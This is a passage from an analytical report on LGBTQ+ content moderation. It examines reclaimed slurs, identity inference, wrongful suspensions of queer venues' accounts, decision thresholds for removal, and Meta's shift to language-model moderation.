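Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge risks to privacy and consent, and of stereotyping or misclassifying people. They say they used the guesses only to train their system and did not publish predictions about individuals. That protects the people in their dataset, but a platform that adopted the method would need to run it on its own users. The model from the second step could then produce a list of people who appear to be LGBTQ+, which an employee could leak or a court could demand. Four of the 12 countries in Wong's study (Ghana, Kenya, Malaysia and Pakistan) still criminalised sex between people of the same sex.

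Most of the people on such a list would probably not be LGBTQ+. If 5% of 10,000 users were LGBTQ+ and a model classified 79% of each group correctly, it would list 395 of the 500 LGBTQ+ users and 1,995 of the 9,500 others, so about five out of six names would be wrong. Real accuracy could be lower, since the 79% that Tedeschini and Fasulo report measures agreement with DeepSeek's guesses, not with what users would say about themselves. The list would be unsafe even with these errors, because a police officer might question everyone on it.

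Failing to identify someone as LGBTQ+ can be dangerous too. Sulmicelli cites research on Danish asylum cases from 2015 to 2019, in which the authorities relied partly on social media profiles to decide whether applicants were really LGBTQ+. Someone who had hidden their sexuality online to stay alive could appear to be lying. An automated guess of "not affiliated" might make that doubt seem scientifically supported.

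Using the guess for moderation would favour people who can safely be open about their sexuality or gender. A gay man in Milan with a rainbow flag in his profile could use the f-word about himself, while a gay man in Nairobi who keeps his profile blank might have the same post deleted. Abusers could easily exploit the system, because adding a flag and pronouns to a profile takes a minute. If that protected posts from deletion, people who want to harass trans women would soon do it. The platform could ask for proof of membership, but nobody can prove that they are bisexual, and the attempt would create an even more sensitive record.

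### Should the rule depend on who is speaking?

Even if a system always guessed speakers' identities correctly, its decisions might be unfair. If a gay man and his straight sister each post "Happy Pride, you glorious (slur)s" under photographs of the same march, a platform that follows QueerReclaimLex's definition might delete only the sister's post.

Defenders of such a rule say the two posts are different acts, even though the words are the same. Outside social media, most people accept that a nickname between brothers can be an insult from a stranger. The gay man risks having the word shouted at him, and by using it he takes away some of its force. His sister doesn't share that risk, and other people at the march cannot know that he has told her she may use it. She can also wish everyone a happy Pride without it. On this view, treating the posts alike would be unequal, because it would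 stop gay people from answering an insult in the way that suits them.

Critics say the platform would be punishing the sister for being straight, when anti-discrimination policies are supposed to make sexual orientation irrelevant. A gay man who hasn't come out is worse off, since he must reveal his sexuality or lose the post. Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. Chance and colleagues' trans interviewee did not feel entitled to use the f-word, but a bisexual woman whose classmates called her that for years might. Belonging to a group also doesn't justify humiliating another member.

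The critics are right to object to a rule that lets only members of a group use a word. But the defenders' main point, that the same words can serve different purposes, does not require such a rule. A platform could judge what the author is doing with the slur, and treat the author's identity as one piece of evidence among others. It could forbid anyone to use a slur to degrade someone, but allow anyone to quote it, report hearing it, argue about it or apply it to themselves. Meta's policy is already close to this, since it lets people use slurs about themselves if they make their intention clear.

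QueerReclaimLex offers some support for this approach. The annotators were less likely to object to an outsider's use of a slur when the text quoted someone, recalled an incident, answered an abuser or discussed the word or the group. They were more likely to object to a member's use of a slur when it described other people. In more than half of cases, the text showed that the author was a member, so a system that interpreted it correctly would not need the author's profile. An outsider could still pretend to be a member by writing "I love being a (slur)", but that would do much less harm than aiming a slur at a stranger.

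A rule about use cannot settle every case. The siblings' posts would probably both stay up, which would disappoint those who think the sister should not use the word. The performer's drag post, "Old queens corrupting the youth again", would remain ambiguous, because its words don't show whether the author is joking. If the platform deletes it, the performer could appeal and point the reviewer to the photograph in the sequinned gown. The reviewer would then learn something about one person who chose to reveal it, and the platform would not have to guess everyone else's sexuality. But a performer who cannot safely come out, even to a reviewer, would still lose the post.

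## How should wrongful removal be weighed against missed abuse?

Wrongly removing one joke about glitter does little harm, but suspending a gay bar's whole account just before its busiest weekend can do much more. If a platform acts less often to avoid such mistakes, it will leave up more abuse like the Polish post about curtains, which encouraged trans people to kill themselves. Researchers know more about wrongful removal than about missed abuse, because people usually notice when a post or account disappears, while a platform that misses an attack has no reason to tell anyone.

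### Who reports losing posts

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed 909 American adults, deliberately recruiting many trans, LGBTQ, conservative and ethnic minority participants. They asked participants whether a social media site had taken down their content or accounts in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with".

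| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Trans participants | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender participants | 26% | 10% |
| Conservatives | 34% | 21% |
| Political moderates | 25% | 10% |
| Black participants | No significant difference from white participants | 16% (white participants: 10%) |

After adjusting for age, income, education and other differences, Haimson and colleagues found that the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for trans participants as for other participants. Conservatives' odds were 1.8 times those of moderates. Gay, lesbian and bisexual participants who were not trans did not lose significantly more content than others, so a single figure for all LGBTQ+ people would have hidden the higher odds for trans participants.

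The survey relied on participants' own accounts, not on platform records. Someone who thought a removal was fair would answer "no", so the figures partly reflect how readily each group disagrees with moderators. The comparison also didn't adjust for how much people posted.

In a second survey, 207 trans, Black or conservative people described content that sites had removed. Of the 66 trans participants, 14 said a site had removed something as "adult" although it seemed to follow the rules, compared with two of the 70 conservatives. One had posted a selfie with their chest taped, and another videos of their cats. A third came out as trans on Facebook, and the post was removed within an hour. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had posts about racism or racial justice removed. Among conservatives, 14 had posts removed that the researchers considered clearly false, often about Covid-19, and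 seven had hate speech removed. One of them had written "I hate LGBT" and received a 30-day ban.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that sites mostly removed conservatives' posts for good reason, while many of the trans and Black participants' removals were mistakes or fell into grey areas. Their examples support this contrast, but the researchers judged posts from descriptions, without seeing most of what had been removed, and they state that they are all politically liberal. One trans participant wrote "Men are trash" about being sexually assaulted. The researchers put this post in the grey area because they think criticising a dominant group differs from criticising a marginalised one. A moderator whose rules protect both sexes equally could have removed it correctly.

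Only one of the 66 trans participants mentioned losing a post for using a slur about themselves. Reclaimed slurs are a major topic in research on hate speech classifiers, but these participants complained far more often about rules on sexual content.

### The suspended accounts of 2026

In July 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the Stud, a San Francisco gay bar with 32,000 followers, the day before a street fair that brings in much of the bar's yearly income. Mission Local's *After outcry, Meta reverses suspension of SoMa queer bar's Instagram page* (2026) reports that the bar blamed hostile users for flagging its old posts as "human trafficking". Metro Weekly (2026) reports that the post in question was over a year old and advertised a trans party. Meta restored the account that evening, after politicians and users protested.

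Similar suspensions occurred elsewhere in the United States, and in Europe, Brazil and Australia. The owner of Catch One, a Los Angeles club, estimated that ticket sales fell by as much as 80% while the club could not promote events as usual on Facebook and Instagram (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*). The founder of a Hamburg arts platform told Ströbele Romero (2026, *Metas Willkür unterworfen*) that festivals had begun to doubt whether the platform was stable, and that some had stopped replying.

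These reports establish that Meta suspended the accounts and that their owners suffered. The cause of the suspensions is less clear and may differ from case to case.

Meta has admitted some automated errors, though the clearest recent one did not involve a queer account. In October 2026 it apologised after its automated systems mistakenly suspended the account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. According to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026), the company said an AI tool had triggered the suspension by reading the account's posts at about four times human speed. The system had apparently reacted to a pattern of activity, not to anything the account posted. Jiang's *Caught in the Filter* cites a January 2025 ABC News report that Meta had blamed a technical error for removing Facebook posts by LGBTQIA+ groups.

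Other cases concern rules on sex. Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Suspends Another Queer SF Venue's Accounts Amid Growing Censorship Concerns*, describes a Virginia man whose Gay Pride page Facebook suspended after he shared an advertisement for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV. The advertisement, which he had just seen on Facebook, showed muscular men in swimming trunks. Facebook said the post broke its rules on nudity or sexual activity. If the advertisement contained no nudity, as he says, Facebook seems to have misapplied its rule. Meta might be applying a strict rule correctly to a leather bar's party photographs, in which case the dispute would be about the rule itself.

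Many owners suspect that Meta is targeting queer people. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, counted 210 removals and severe restrictions affecting queer and reproductive health groups in 2025, up from 81 in 2024, according to Queerguru's *Meta shuts down global accounts linked to abortion advice and queer content*. In April 2026, it counted more than 100 suspended LGBTQIA+ and sexual health accounts on Instagram, as DNA Magazine's *Sydney Sauna Lost Its Instagram… So Did 100 Other LGBTQIA+ Accounts* reports. Some of the rise may come from more people knowing where to report. Showing that Meta suspends gay bars unusually often would also require comparing the share of gay bars' accounts it suspends with the share for other bars.

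Meta replied in December 2025 that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on group affiliation are "baseless" (PinkNews' *Meta now accused of banning abortion advice accounts after LGBTQ+ 'censorship'* (2025)). Meta denied a motive but did not address whether its systems make more mistakes about queer accounts, which could happen under identical rules and without intent. It could answer that question by publishing error rates.

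Meta's silence about individual cases encourages suspicion. Anthem Orlando, a Florida nightclub, received a notice two days after the city's Pride weekend that named no post or specific rule, according to The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026). Mayworm and colleagues use the term "folk theories" for the explanations users develop when moderation is hard to understand. These theories can be right, but repeated unexplained suspensions are not enough to confirm them.

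When account owners received a reason, it was seldom hate speech. Star Observer's *More Australian LGBTQIA+ Social Media Accounts Shut Down By Meta* reports that Meta cited "human exploitation", drugs, guns or unspecified violations when it shut down the accounts of five Australian venues. Better hate speech labels would probably have saved few of these accounts.

### How much abuse gets through

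The evidence on missed abuse is weaker. The most prominent recent figure comes from a 2025 survey by All Out, GLAAD and the campaign group UltraViolet, in which 92% of LGBT+ respondents said they felt less safe after Meta relaxed its rules. This measures how safe people felt, not how much abuse they experienced. All Out's announcement of the survey also does not explain how the groups recruited respondents. If they mostly asked their own supporters, people already worried about Meta would be over-represented, and the 92% would not apply to LGBT+ users in general.

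Individual failures, such as Meta's handling of the Polish post, are easier to establish. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem*, a November 2026 commentary, alleges that Meta almost never acts on reports about openly hateful accounts, but gives no figures. According to EFF, internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked showed that algorithms for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, while Meta's systems often failed to detect hate speech. A company can therefore delete too much and too little at once, and counting deletions does not show which error is more common.

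Reliable figures would require a random sample of what LGBTQ+ users see, checked for abuse by people before and after a rule change. Checking only reported posts would miss attacks in closed groups, where the targets never see them. Without such figures, a platform has to choose its threshold knowing much more about users whose posts it wrongly removes than about those it fails to protect.

### The threshold rule

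Suppose a classifier gives the probability *p* that a post is hateful, and the platform must either remove the post or leave it alone. Let C_wrong be the cost of removing a harmless post and C_miss the cost of leaving up a hateful one. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, the two choices cost:

removing the post: (1 − p) × C_wrong

leaving it up: p × C_miss

The platform should remove the post when leaving it up would cost more, that is, when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong. Rearranging gives:

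p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Only the ratio between the costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on either harm.

| Judgement about the costs | Threshold | Harmless posts among those right at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| Wrongful removal three times as bad | 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| Missed abuse four times as bad | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 4 in 5 |

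Someone who thinks missed abuse is four times as bad as wrongful removal must accept that, among posts that only just qualify for removal, four out of five will be harmless.

The rule can also be used to infer the relative weight of the two errors from a threshold. A threshold of *t* implies that a wrongful removal is t / (1 − t) times as bad as missed abuse. If a platform can only delete a post or leave it alone, a threshold of 0.9 implies a ratio of nine to one, and 0.8 implies four to one. A manager who lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 has more than halved the relative weight of wrongful removal, perhaps while thinking of the change as a technical adjustment.

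Suspending an account should require much more certainty than deleting a post. If wrongly suspending an account is 50 times as bad as wrongly leaving it up, the platform should suspend it only when the probability that suspension is warranted exceeds 50/51, or about 0.98. A wrongful suspension does more harm when accounts are linked. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, told Ströbele Romero that Meta took down his Facebook account and, because they were linked to it, the Instagram accounts of a queer podcast and of a business that lends equipment to queer and trans artists.

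### The same score for different speakers

The rule works only if *p* is the real probability that a post is hateful. The simple classifier in the previous section gave "I am gay" a score of 0.60, so a platform that used that score as *p* and considered both errors equally bad would delete the sentence.

A score can also be right on average and wrong for particular groups. Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged 15.5% of texts containing slurs harmful if a member of the targeted group wrote them, and 82.4% if an outsider did. A classifier that sees only the text must give both versions the same score. Suppose outsiders write 60% of such posts. The average probability of harm is then

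0.6 × 0.824 + 0.4 × 0.155 ≈ 0.56

If the platform treats a wrongful removal as equally bad as a missed abusive post, it removes all of the posts. About 18% of the outsiders' posts it removes are harmless, compared with about 85% of the members' posts. If members write 60% of the posts instead, the average probability of harm falls to 0.42 and the platform leaves everything up, including the outsiders' abuse. The group that posts more therefore determines how the platform treats both. Dorn and colleagues' texts were not typical posts, so the real gap between the groups may be smaller, but any gap will have this effect.

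Separate thresholds for group members and outsiders would correct the scores, but the platform would have to know who belongs to which group, which would be dangerous. It would be safer to give the classifier more of the conversation and to measure errors among volunteers who state their identity.

Unequal removal rates don't always come from misleading scores, though. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, and 80% of the posts scored 0.8 break the rules in both groups. One group writes 100 posts with that score and the other writes 10. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.75 wrongly removes 20 of the first group's posts and two of the second's, although each removal was equally well founded. If Haimson and colleagues are right, some of the removals conservatives experienced happened this way. Many of the trans participants' removals look more like the slur example, where the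 system misjudges what a post means. A platform that aimed only for equal removal rates would not distinguish between these two problems.

### Arguments about the weights

People who put free expression first want C_wrong to be high. A deleted post disappears for everyone, including readers who wanted it, while a reader who dislikes a post can scroll past or answer it. People who see others' posts wrongly removed also become more careful about what they post. In a 2025 joint declaration that EFF quotes, free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship". The argument is particularly strong for disputed opinions, such as the invented post about women's races, because the platform may be wrong about the moral question as well as the author's meaning.

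But abuse also silences people, as the Oversight Board's minority argued about the two gender identity videos. Concern for free expression is therefore a reason to avoid both wrongful removals and missed abuse. It favours a high threshold for removal only if wrongful removals silence more people than missed abuse does, and nobody has measured whether they do.

The harm-prevention argument is that missed abuse can do more severe harm than wrongful removal. Platforms can usually restore a wrongly deleted post, but they can't undo a suicide or make people forget that a colleague is gay. This supports a low removal threshold for threats, encouragement of suicide and posts that reveal someone's sexuality. The case is much weaker for insults, because hateful posts are rare and a low threshold would also remove a great many harmless ones. Restoring a post also doesn't always repair the damage, for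 example when a party advertisement is restored after the party has taken place.

People who put equality first care about who suffers each error as well as how many errors there are. DSA Observatory (2023) writes that moderation determines "who is protected and who is considered a threat". A gay teenager in a hostile town may have no other contact with queer people, so losing an online group hurts them more than it would hurt someone with friends nearby. Abuse also does more damage to people who already face it offline. People who put equality first therefore have reason to give extra weight to queer people's losses from both kinds of error, which does not by itself favour a higher or a lower threshold. Platforms do have a reason to spend money on reducing both errors for the people who suffer most from them.

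Some conservatives would object that weighting losses by group is unequal, and that a platform owes every user the same rule. Haimson and colleagues openly take the opposite view, centring the concerns of people they consider oppressed. A platform can avoid part of this dispute by weighting losses by the kind of act instead of by group. It could set a threshold of 0.2 for acting on a possible death threat, whoever the target is, and 0.9 for deleting an argument about sports rules. That would protect queer people from the worst abuse and keep their critics' ordinary arguments from being deleted, though it would leave up some posts that many trans people find degrading.

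### Alternatives to deletion

The threshold rule changes when a platform can do more than delete a post or leave it alone. Suppose deleting a harmless post and leaving up a hateful one each do 1 unit of harm, and the platform can also cover a post with a warning that readers must click past. A warning does 0.1 units of harm if the post is harmless, because some readers won't bother to click, and 0.4 if it is hateful, because some people will still read it. If *p* is the probability that the post is hateful, the average harm from a warning is 0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.4 × *p*. This is lower than the harm from leaving the post alone when *p* is above about 0.14, and lower than the harm from deleting it when *p* is below about 0.69. With these invented figures, a platform without warnings would delete every post above 0.5, while a platform with them would keep posts between 0.5 and 0.69 up behind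 a warning, and readers could choose not to open them.

A warning can still insult the person who posted the content. If a platform puts a couple's wedding photograph behind a "sensitive content" screen, the couple may reasonably feel that it has called their marriage indecent.

Personal filters let users choose their own thresholds for hiding posts. Wrongly filtering a post does less harm than wrongly deleting it, because other people can still see it. But a filter cannot stop strangers from reading a threat that includes someone's address, and it leaves the targets of abuse to do the work of avoiding it.

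Showing a post to fewer people may be harder to challenge than deleting it, even though it sounds milder. Maxwell reports that Meta reserves the right to limit the reach of posts that break none of its rules. A performer who isn't told that their posts have been limited may not know it, and so has no decision to appeal.

Human review is worthwhile when reviewers are accurate enough. If a review adds a loss of 0.05 and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, sending a post to a person has an average loss of 0.15, which is lower than that of either automatic choice whenever *p* is between 0.15 and 0.85. If reviewers were wrong three times out of five, as they were about the Arabic post on reclaimed words, the average loss would be 0.65 and review would never be worthwhile. One post is little evidence about reviewers in general, but the calculation shows why hiring people without the right language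 or knowledge may achieve nothing.

### Appeals, and what EFF recommends

An appeal can supply missing context, but on Meta's platforms the process often fails. Soza Martínez followed a link to contest his suspension and found a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. According to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026), Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, wrote that users with disabled accounts often cannot appeal, or find the process opaque or impractical. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another AI system often handles the appeal. If both systems were trained on the same labels, the second will tend to repeat the first's mistake.

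Several owners recovered their accounts only after a journalist or politician contacted Meta. Jimenez Larios (2026) found in *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta's moderation machine* that some San Francisco venues' pages returned within a day and others never did. Relying on journalists or politicians to intervene favours well-connected bars in large cities over a support group in a small town.

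In July 2026, York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, set out eight recommendations for EFF. Five are mainly about how companies run their systems:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how automation affects decisions
- audit systems regularly for bias, especially in neglected languages and for marginalised groups
- assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results
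- hold outside contractors to the same standards

A sixth recommendation is that companies let users appeal, add context and get a prompt decision from a human moderator. The last two are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation, and should not dictate technical designs that favour or disfavour particular expression.

EFF accepts that automation can spare moderators from looking at horrific material and might become more accurate. The main objection to human appeals is their cost. If users made 200,000 appeals a day and each took three minutes to review, a company would need 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. That would be expensive but possible for a company of Meta's size, and far cheaper than having people review every post.

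The recommendation on appeals covers only people whose content a platform has removed. It would not have helped the eleven people who reported the Polish post, because they were complaining that Meta had left it up. A fair system would also let the target of an attack ask a human reviewer to reconsider a rejected report. Hostile users could abuse that right to harass queer accounts, as the Stud says they did with ordinary reports, so the platform would have to limit repeated complaints about the same post.

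The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some of what EFF wants. Platforms must give a clear and specific reason when they restrict an account. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it does this, but several of the people she interviewed had received no specific reason. Meta did not answer when she asked whether a human always oversees appeals. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) examines the human rights standards behind the EU's requirements for human involvement in moderation.

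Laws can also shift the balance without mentioning automation. If a government fines a platform for every hateful post it misses but not for wrongful removals, C_miss rises for the company while C_wrong stays the same. The company then has a reason to lower its threshold so that software deletes more, even though neither error has become more or less harmful to the people it affects.

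## What changes when language models do the labelling?

Meta began allowing claims that gay people are mentally ill in January 2025. A classifier trained before then would go on flagging them until engineers retrained it on new labels. A large language model can take the written rule as input instead. The platform's software builds a prompt, the text to which the model responds, out of the policy, the post and an instruction about how to answer. An invented prompt might begin:

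> Remove posts that link LGBTQ+ people with harm to children. Leave up posts whose author is plainly joking about that accusation. Answer "remove", "keep" or "unsure", and give a reason.

The model then receives the drag post and generates a reply, and the software acts on the verdict. Given only the post's words, the model might answer "remove", because the post accuses queens of corrupting the young. If the software adds that the author is a drag performer, the answer might change to "keep". If someone at the company deletes the second sentence of the policy, the software could remove the post that afternoon without anyone labelling anything.

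### A real prompt, and a policy manual

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, published the full prompt from their experiment. It tells the model to act as an experienced human annotator and defines hate speech as hostile, malicious language aimed at people because of innate characteristics. Under the prompt, a slur aimed at any person or group also counts as hate speech, even if the target doesn't belong to the group the slur insults, as in a comment that calls Donald Trump the f-word. The model may answer "yes", "no" or "maybe".

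The prompt's definition of hate speech conflicts with its rule about slurs when one drag queen affectionately calls another the f-word. The greeting isn't hostile or malicious, but it does aim a slur at a person. A model that applied the slur rule literally would call it hate speech, so one sentence in a prompt can determine how a model labels reclaimed slurs. The prompt also requires a non-empty list of the groups that the hate speech targets. A model therefore has to name a targeted group even for a harmless post, which may push it towards finding hate.

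Some researchers combine a written policy with training. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned the detailed labels of several meme datasets, including PrideMM, into policy manuals and added descriptions from the original annotation guidelines. They trained a model to choose the dataset's label with the manual in its prompt. They then trained it to write an explanation before each answer, rewarding answers that matched the dataset's label. A further reward encouraged high confidence in matching answers and low confidence in the others. The model outperformed earlier systems.

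Changing the manual would not fully replace the policy, because this model was also trained on labels that people assigned under the old guidelines. The training rewards the model for matching PrideMM's single label, even for a meme that would divide the public, so the model learns to label such memes confidently.

The explanations could help a moderator spot a misreading. But Mei and colleagues compared them with human-written reasons only on a dataset of general hateful memes, because only that dataset included such reasons. Their results do not show whether the explanations for LGBTQ+ memes are good.

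### Where the human judgement went

Whoever writes the policy now makes many of the decisions that annotators used to make one post at a time. This could improve labelling, since one careful sentence about reclaimed slurs might prevent thousands of hasty judgements, but a careless sentence would affect just as many posts.

A model's labels depend on its training as well as on the policy it is given. Companies commonly ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people preferred. If they preferred caution about sexual slang, the model may be cautious about it whatever the policy says. Pan and colleagues' best model matched about two-thirds of PrideMM's labels before it received any rules, and the rules added only five percentage points. Guessing would match about half, which suggests that the model gained more from its earlier training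 than from the rules. Similarly, Dorn and colleagues found that telling LLaMA 2 who had written a post hardly changed its precision on reclaimed slurs until they added worked examples.

Annotators still supply the labels used to test the model. If they missed the joke in the drag post, an engineer who wants a higher score may reword the prompt until the model makes the same mistake.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

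A company could try to get several viewpoints from one model by assigning it personas, such as a gay man or a conservative Christian. Giorgi and colleagues tested this on 135,556 labels that 8,472 American crowd workers had given to social media posts from 2019. For each label, they gave a model called Solar the annotator's gender, sexuality, race, religion, politics and other details, and asked it to label the same post. They could then compare each human label with the matching persona's label.

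They examined 1,950 combinations of an annotator group and a target group, such as Christian annotators and bisexual targets. For each, they compared the annotator group's labels with everyone else's on the same posts. The human labels differed significantly in 900 combinations (46%), and the personas' labels in only 65 (3%).

To measure the direction of a difference, they counted the pairs of labels in which the group member was harsher than the other person, and those in which the member was more lenient:

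intensity = (harsher − more lenient) / (harsher + more lenient)

The intensity is 1 if the group is always the harsher side in a disagreement and −1 if it is always the more lenient side. A second measure, prevalence, is the share of all pairs that disagree. For example, when Solar was given a Christian persona and the target was bisexual people, the intensity was −0.84 and the prevalence was 0.27. Out of 100 pairs, 27 disagreed, and the Christian persona was more lenient in about 25 of those and harsher in about two.

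Among the human annotators, trans women were harsher than others on posts attacking gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Men were harsher than others on posts attacking gay people, taking the harsher side in 87% of disagreements (an intensity of 0.74). Trans annotators and others differed strongly and often on posts about trans people. Across all targets, annotators had only a mild tendency to be harsher about attacks on their own group. Giorgi and colleagues point out that they have no correct labels to compare with, so a harsher group may be noticing something that others miss.

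The findings about small groups are shaky. The published totals imply at most 67 trans annotators, who labelled an average of about 17 posts each. That is roughly 1,100 labels across all subjects, yet the comparison between trans women and others on posts about gay people reports 4,880. That figure must count pairs of labels, so each label is counted once for every other person who labelled the same post, and a few people could account for much of the result. The paper also lists lesbians among the most lenient annotators, but its gay, bisexual, straight and "other" categories already include everyone who gave a sexuality.

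Telling Solar to answer as a member of a group did not generally produce that group's judgements. Across the 36 combinations where both people and personas showed a significant difference, the intensities were practically unrelated (a correlation of −0.105, where 1 would be a perfect match). One exception was that male personas, like real men, judged attacks on gay people more harshly.

The 3% does not show that the model was fairer than people, because the method compares a model's personas with one another. A model that gave every persona the opinions of a 40-year-old straight man would appear to have no bias. Other studies that Giorgi and colleagues cite found that language models lean left on subjects such as immigration and gun rights.

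Solar and the three other models they tried date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than current ones. Current models may be much better at taking on a persona, but that would not necessarily make them accurate about the opinions of the people they imitate. Lowmanstone and colleagues found in 2026 that even algorithms trained on people's own labels were worst at predicting the labels of annotators who often disagreed with others.

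### One verdict everywhere

Prompting a language model to moderate posts would make decisions more consistent. Five Arabic-speaking reviewers reached conflicting decisions about the same post on reclaimed words, whereas one model with one policy will usually treat identical posts alike. The model can also use a caption, a conversation or a profile, if the platform supplies them. However, reading context better does not guarantee better labels. In Suvarna and colleagues' test, GPT-4o matched LGBTQ+ annotators' labels on only one more post than the best dedicated moderation tool.

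Consistency becomes a problem if many platforms use the same model. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026), describes an "algorithmic monoculture" in which most platforms adapt one of a few large models, so decisions made in training those models affect speech on every platform that uses them.

Suppose ten platforms each have a 20% chance of misreading a performer's joke and removing it. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one platform removes the joke, but only about a one in ten million chance that all ten do. If all ten use the same model and policy, there is a 20% chance that they all remove it and an 80% chance that none do. The average number of removals is two in both cases. With a shared model, though, a performer whose joke is removed from one platform cannot post it on another, and performers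 who make similar jokes are likely to lose theirs everywhere too. Platforms can reduce this risk by writing different policies, but only to the extent that the model follows them.

A single verdict also hides disagreement. If 40 out of 100 people find the post about women's races hateful, a set of human labels can record that split, while a model run 100 times may output "keep" every time. An engineer could prompt the model for the best argument on each side, which would help a reviewer but would not show how many people accept each argument.

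The public can read a written policy, unlike the millions of numbers inside a classifier, but only if the company publishes the prompt it actually uses. Meta already has internal guidance beyond its public rules, and the Oversight Board found that guidance lacking in the case of the Polish curtain post. A company can also change its rules within hours, which lets it introduce a bad rule as quickly as it can correct one, and it no longer needs to explain the change to thousands of reviewers who might object.

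### Meta's move to AI review

Meta is now moving to language models for moderation on Facebook and Instagram. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the "more advanced AI systems" the company announced in March are built on large language models. Until then, Meta had paid people at firms such as Accenture to review posts. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but because one figure counts people and the other counts languages, they don't show how many more users benefit. Meta also says that its rules are not changing and that each system must consistently outperform existing methods before it takes over.

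Meta also says the systems can adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures", which is what many drag performers would need. But its example is a fake website that imitated a sporting goods shop, where the system identified the real logo, the unusually low prices and the suspicious address. This gives little evidence of whether the system can distinguish "sapatão" used as an insult from the same word used fondly by one Brazilian lesbian about another.

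AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta wants AI to take over more than 90% of reviews for specific content formats by the end of the year.

On 25 November 2026, the *Guardian* reported the concerns of several unnamed Meta employees, who said mass layoffs had accompanied the move to AI. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), an employee tried several times to raise a problem with a particular team and found that the whole team had gone. Harrison Dupré reports that employees also told the *Guardian* that users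 now have more trouble getting a mistake corrected.

The employees are reliable sources on the layoffs and the missing teams, but less reliable on how often the systems make mistakes across billions of posts. People who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also notice the systems' failures more than their successes. Meta rejected the criticism, citing its figure that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans.

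One employee's point that faster systems can make mistakes on a greater scale is compatible with Meta's figure. If human reviewers make a million decisions a day and get 10% wrong, they make 100,000 mistakes. A system with a 13% lower error rate would get 8.7% wrong. If it made three million decisions a day because each one costs little, it would make 261,000 mistakes. It would also catch more abuse, so the larger number of mistakes does not by itself make it worse. But the remaining employees would have more than twice as many mistakes to correct, in teams that may be half their former size.

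There is still a strong argument for replacing some human review. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who observes that people complain about traumatised workers when humans moderate, and about lost jobs and accountability when AI does. A company could address both complaints by giving AI the most horrific material and keeping people for drag humour and coded insults. Meta describes its plan in roughly these terms, but the employees say it has cut some of the people who make the nuanced decisions.

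### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board's co-chairs cautiously welcomed Meta's announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that the systems might reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also noted that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly. They were more concerned that language models might in effect determine what people may say without human rights being central to their design. They urged Meta to publish its test results and audit how the systems perform in real use.

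On 1 October 2026 the Board opened an inquiry that will produce guidance for the whole industry. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invited public comments on these subjects:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- when a system should pass a post to a person
- how models can use context without bias or invented facts
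- neglected languages, images, video and sound
- what platforms should tell users, including about appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

Meta has given the Board early access to its new system, which could make the guidance much better informed than outside research. But because the access is confidential, readers may have to take some of the Board's conclusions on trust. The list also leaves out the question of who should write the correct answers for the tests, which matters greatly for LGBTQ+ topics.

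Models that misread humour can harm different groups in opposite ways. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by CyberWell, a non-profit that works against antisemitism, warns that people use humour and coded language to make hatred look harmless, such as a juice box emoji that stands for "Jews" because the words sound alike. Drag performers have the reverse problem, since their humour makes harmless posts look hateful. Instructing a model to be suspicious of jokes would help with the problem CyberWell describes but would hurt drag performers. The model would have to work out the purpose of each joke, as a human reviewer would.

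### GLAAD's framework and its critics

GLAAD is more hopeful about automated moderation in *Build for Everyone*, its June 2026 framework for companies that develop or use AI, than its criticism of Meta might suggest. It writes that AI could apply detailed rules, detect coded abuse and identify new slurs as they emerge. It also warns that systems can suppress LGBTQ+ speech, and that hostile users can exploit them by mass-reporting a post.

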